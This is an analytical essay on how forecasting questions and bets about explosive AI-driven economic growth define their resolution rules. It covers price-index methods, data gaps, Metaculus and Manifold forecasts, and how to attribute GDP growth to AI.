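Rules that require consecutive years of high growth are more sensitive to errors in the published figures. Suppose growth is really 30% a year and each published figure is equally likely to be slightly too high or slightly too low. One year then has an even chance of passing a 30% threshold, and three years in a row have a one in eight chance if the errors are independent. A rule based on total growth over the whole period is safer, because an error in the output figure for a middle year cancels out.

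The simplest remedy is to specify in advance which estimate will count. Manifold's *Will AGI cause US nominal GDP to at least double* uses the first published estimate for the full year 2035. That gives an early answer, though it may later turn out to be wrong. Waiting a year or two for a better estimate makes more sense for a historical record than for a decision about safety.

### When prices change too fast or the statistics stop

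Real growth depends on the prices that statisticians use to add different goods together. The choice of prices barely matters when prices change slowly, but AI could make some services much cheaper in a single year.

Suppose AI services make up 30 of an economy's 100 units of spending. In one year the quantity of these services doubles and their price halves, while the quantity and price of everything else stay the same.

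| Method | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first year's prices | 100 | 130 | 30% |
| At the second year's prices | 85 | 100 | 18% |
| Geometric mean of the two growth factors | | | 24% |
| Spending, with no adjustment for prices | 100 | 100 | 0% |

The same year passes a 30% test with the first method but would fail even a 20% test with the second. BEA uses the geometric mean of the two for US output. The gap between the methods grows as prices change more, and a service that did not exist in the first year has no price from that year. A growth rule for a period of very rapid change should therefore specify the method as well as the source, because statisticians using different methods could disagree about whether a year's growth was explosive.

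Dropping the price adjustment doesn't solve the problem, because inflation then counts as growth. The US market just mentioned requires current-dollar GDP to double in ten years, an average rise of 7.2% a year. With real growth of 2%, inflation of about 5% would be enough.

A fixed sum of money is an unreliable stake for a bet on explosive growth. Caplan and Barnett instead bet the later value of shares in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, bought in July 2023. The loser owes the value of $2,000 worth of those shares if it is Caplan, or $500 worth if it is Barnett. Caplan's reason was that $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett turned out to be right.

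Governments might also stop publishing statistics during a war or after a takeover by AI. The US market allows a comparable government source if BEA's data are temporarily unavailable, but this helps only if the government still publishes something. Under Barnett's rules for *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, the answer is no if no institution has recorded the required rise by the deadline. Missing data would then count as evidence of ordinary growth, even though growth might be very unusual in such a world. It would be better to declare such a case undecided. Caplan and Barnett similarly call off their bet if either of them dies.

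### What Metaculus forecasters expect under different rules

The table gives the newest available Metaculus forecasts for three of the rules and for transformative AI. The first forecast comes from Longterm Wiki's copy of the site, the second from Metaculus itself, and the last two from the list of related forecasts beside the Metaculus question *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*.

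| Event | Median date or probability | Forecasters | Date of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output exceeds 130% of its earlier peak | October 2059 | 114 | 26 February 2026 |
| Ten-year average growth exceeds 6% | December 2052 | 36 | June 2025 |
| Output doubles within four years, before 2050 | 40% | 94 | 4 June 2026 |
| Transformative AI arrives | June 2039 | 174 | 4 June 2026 |

The median date for the 130% rule is seven years later than the one for the ten-year average and 20 years later than the one for transformative AI, but these gaps may not be due to the rule itself. Different people answered each question, at different times, and the groups are small. The medians also shift. In Metaculus data from November 2025, the forecast for the 130% rule was January 2055. Three months later, with the same number of forecasters, the forecast date had moved almost five years further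 into the future, which is more than half the seven-year gap.

Comparing the rules at a single deadline removes most of the apparent difference between them. In the February forecast for the 130% rule, the middle half ran from August 2038 to 2134, so forecasters put the chance of passing by 2050 between 25% and 50%. The chance for the ten-year average was also between 25% and 50%, probably near 50%, because its median is only three years after 2050. The 40% chance of a four-year doubling falls within the same range. Output that doubles in four years almost always brings the ten-year average above 6%, so the average should be at least as likely to pass by any given date, and the forecasts are roughly consistent with that.

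Other forecasts on the site are much harder to reconcile. A forecast of the highest growth in any single year of this century appears beside Matthew_Barnett's *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* (2020). Its 51 forecasters give a median of 11.2% and an upper quartile of 30.1%, which implies about a one-in-four chance of a year above 30% by 2100. The forecasters of the 130% rule think it will more likely than not be met by 2059. Any year that meets the rule has growth above 30%, so they give about twice the probability to a slightly more demanding event with an earlier deadline. The two forecasts may come from different dates, but the most likely explanation is that the two groups hold different views about AI.

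Manifold has the same problem. In July 2025, traders on *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* gave the 130% rule a 45% chance of being met by 2043. That is hard to reconcile with another Manifold market, which has stood at 28% for world growth above 21% at any time this century, a lower threshold with 57 more years to reach it.

One forecaster can change the median of a very small group. Metaculus forecasters have estimated the number of computing operations in the largest AI training run before the first year of 30% growth. The median was 3.7 × 10²⁹ with seven forecasters in February 2026. It was 15 times as high with eight in June, then fell by about two thirds with nine in July.

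Between November 2025 and February 2026, the median forecast for transformative AI moved two years earlier, from May 2042 to May 2040, while the median for the 130% rule moved later. Perhaps forecasters now expect a longer delay between capable AI and its economic effects. Forecasts of how long after AGI world output will first be 25% above every previous year offer a little support for this, rising from 3.4 years in October 2025 to 4.1 in February 2026 and 5.1 in June. But only two people joined that forecast over those eight months, and the median for transformative AI has also moved back and forth. In Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), it was November 2039 when there were 161 forecasters, then moved to 2042 before returning to 2040.

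Two forecasts about the years after AGI may be compatible, although their growth figures differ widely. In a reading from later in 2026, 35 forecasters on Metaculus expected average world growth of 7.4% five years after AGI, down from 9.3% in October 2024. The other forecast is that output will jump by 25% at about the same time. If the 7.4% is a five-year average, the two forecasts describe nearly the same path under different rules, because one year of 25% growth and four years of 3% average 7.1%.

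Measuring a rule's effect would require the same people to forecast the same future under each rule. The follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament comes closest to this. Hadshar reports that the 78 superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that could fully replace human labour or power a comparably profound transformation. They gave only a 3.8% chance of transformative AI under the survey's growth-based definition. A difference that large within one group suggests that the definition matters a great deal, but the two definitions differ in much more than duration, and some respondents gave inconsistent answers about the growth test.

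### Requiring AI to be the cause

None of the five rules in the first table has a condition about why output grew, but some people add one. An example is the Manifold market *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?*, whose creator treats such growth as a sign that superintelligence has arrived. The country must have more than two million people and a score above 0.80 on the Human Development Index, a measure of income, education and life expectancy. In August 2025 the market stood at 26%, with apparently only seven traders.

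According to a note in the market's description, labelled as AI-generated, whoever resolves the market should wait for full-year data for 2030, ideally until early 2031, and for an analysis of the cause by the OECD, the IMF, the World Bank or a consensus of economists. If the cause remains in dispute, they can leave the market unresolved and alert the moderators. The note adds that only AI could plausibly raise GDP so much.

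Ireland is a counterexample. It easily meets the conditions on population and development, and the asset transfers of 2015 raised its GDP by about a quarter. So the words "due to AI" matter more than the market's creator seems to think. Even those words may not be enough, since an AI company could move its models and patents to a small country, and GDP there could jump because of AI even though AI did no more work there than before.

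The phrase is also ambiguous when growth has several causes. Suppose a country grows by 22%, of which 3 percentage points are ordinary growth, 8 come from rebuilding after a war and 11 come from AI.

- If AI must supply the whole 20 points by itself, the country fails.
- If growth only has to fall below 20% without AI, the country passes, because it would have grown by 11%.
- If AI has to be the largest single cause, the country passes again.

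The second reading is too generous by itself because a war boom with 19.5% growth would qualify if AI added one more percentage point. The first may be too strict, since it excludes an economy in which AI more than quadrupled the ordinary growth rate. A reasonable compromise would be to require AI to account for at least half of the growth above the ordinary rate, and to name the person who decides whether it does.

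That person would need evidence besides GDP. If a boom comes from the feedback loop between AI and output described in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, the number of AI systems and the work they do should rise quickly along with output. Growth should also be faster in industries and countries that use AI heavily than in similar ones that restrict it. Comparisons between countries will understate the effect if the slower ones benefit from cheap imports, and machines, workers and AI may raise output jointly, so that their contributions can't be neatly separated. The estimate of AI's contribution would therefore be rough, but good enough to distinguish 2 percentage points of growth from 20.

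A rule that requires AI to be the cause of growth still needs a peak clause. Imagine that after an accident, a government switches off the AI systems its economy depends on, and output falls from 100 to 70. A year later the government allows them back on, and output rises to 95. Growth is 36%, and AI caused it on any reading, but the economy is still poorer than before the accident.

Many forecasters avoid judging what caused the growth. The title of the US nominal GDP market mentions AGI as a cause, but its numerical target is just twice the GDP of 2025. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the parties have a combined $300,000 at stake on a test of output per person alone. With that much money involved, a clear test is probably better than a long argument about causes, even if the test might count a boom that AI didn't cause.

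A simpler way to link growth to AI is by timing. In October 2025, 174 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 58% chance of world growth of at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI. Someone still has to decide when human-level AI arrived, but no one has to explain what caused the growth. This test excludes every boom before the AI exists, but it would wrongly count a war boom or a rebound within the 15 years.
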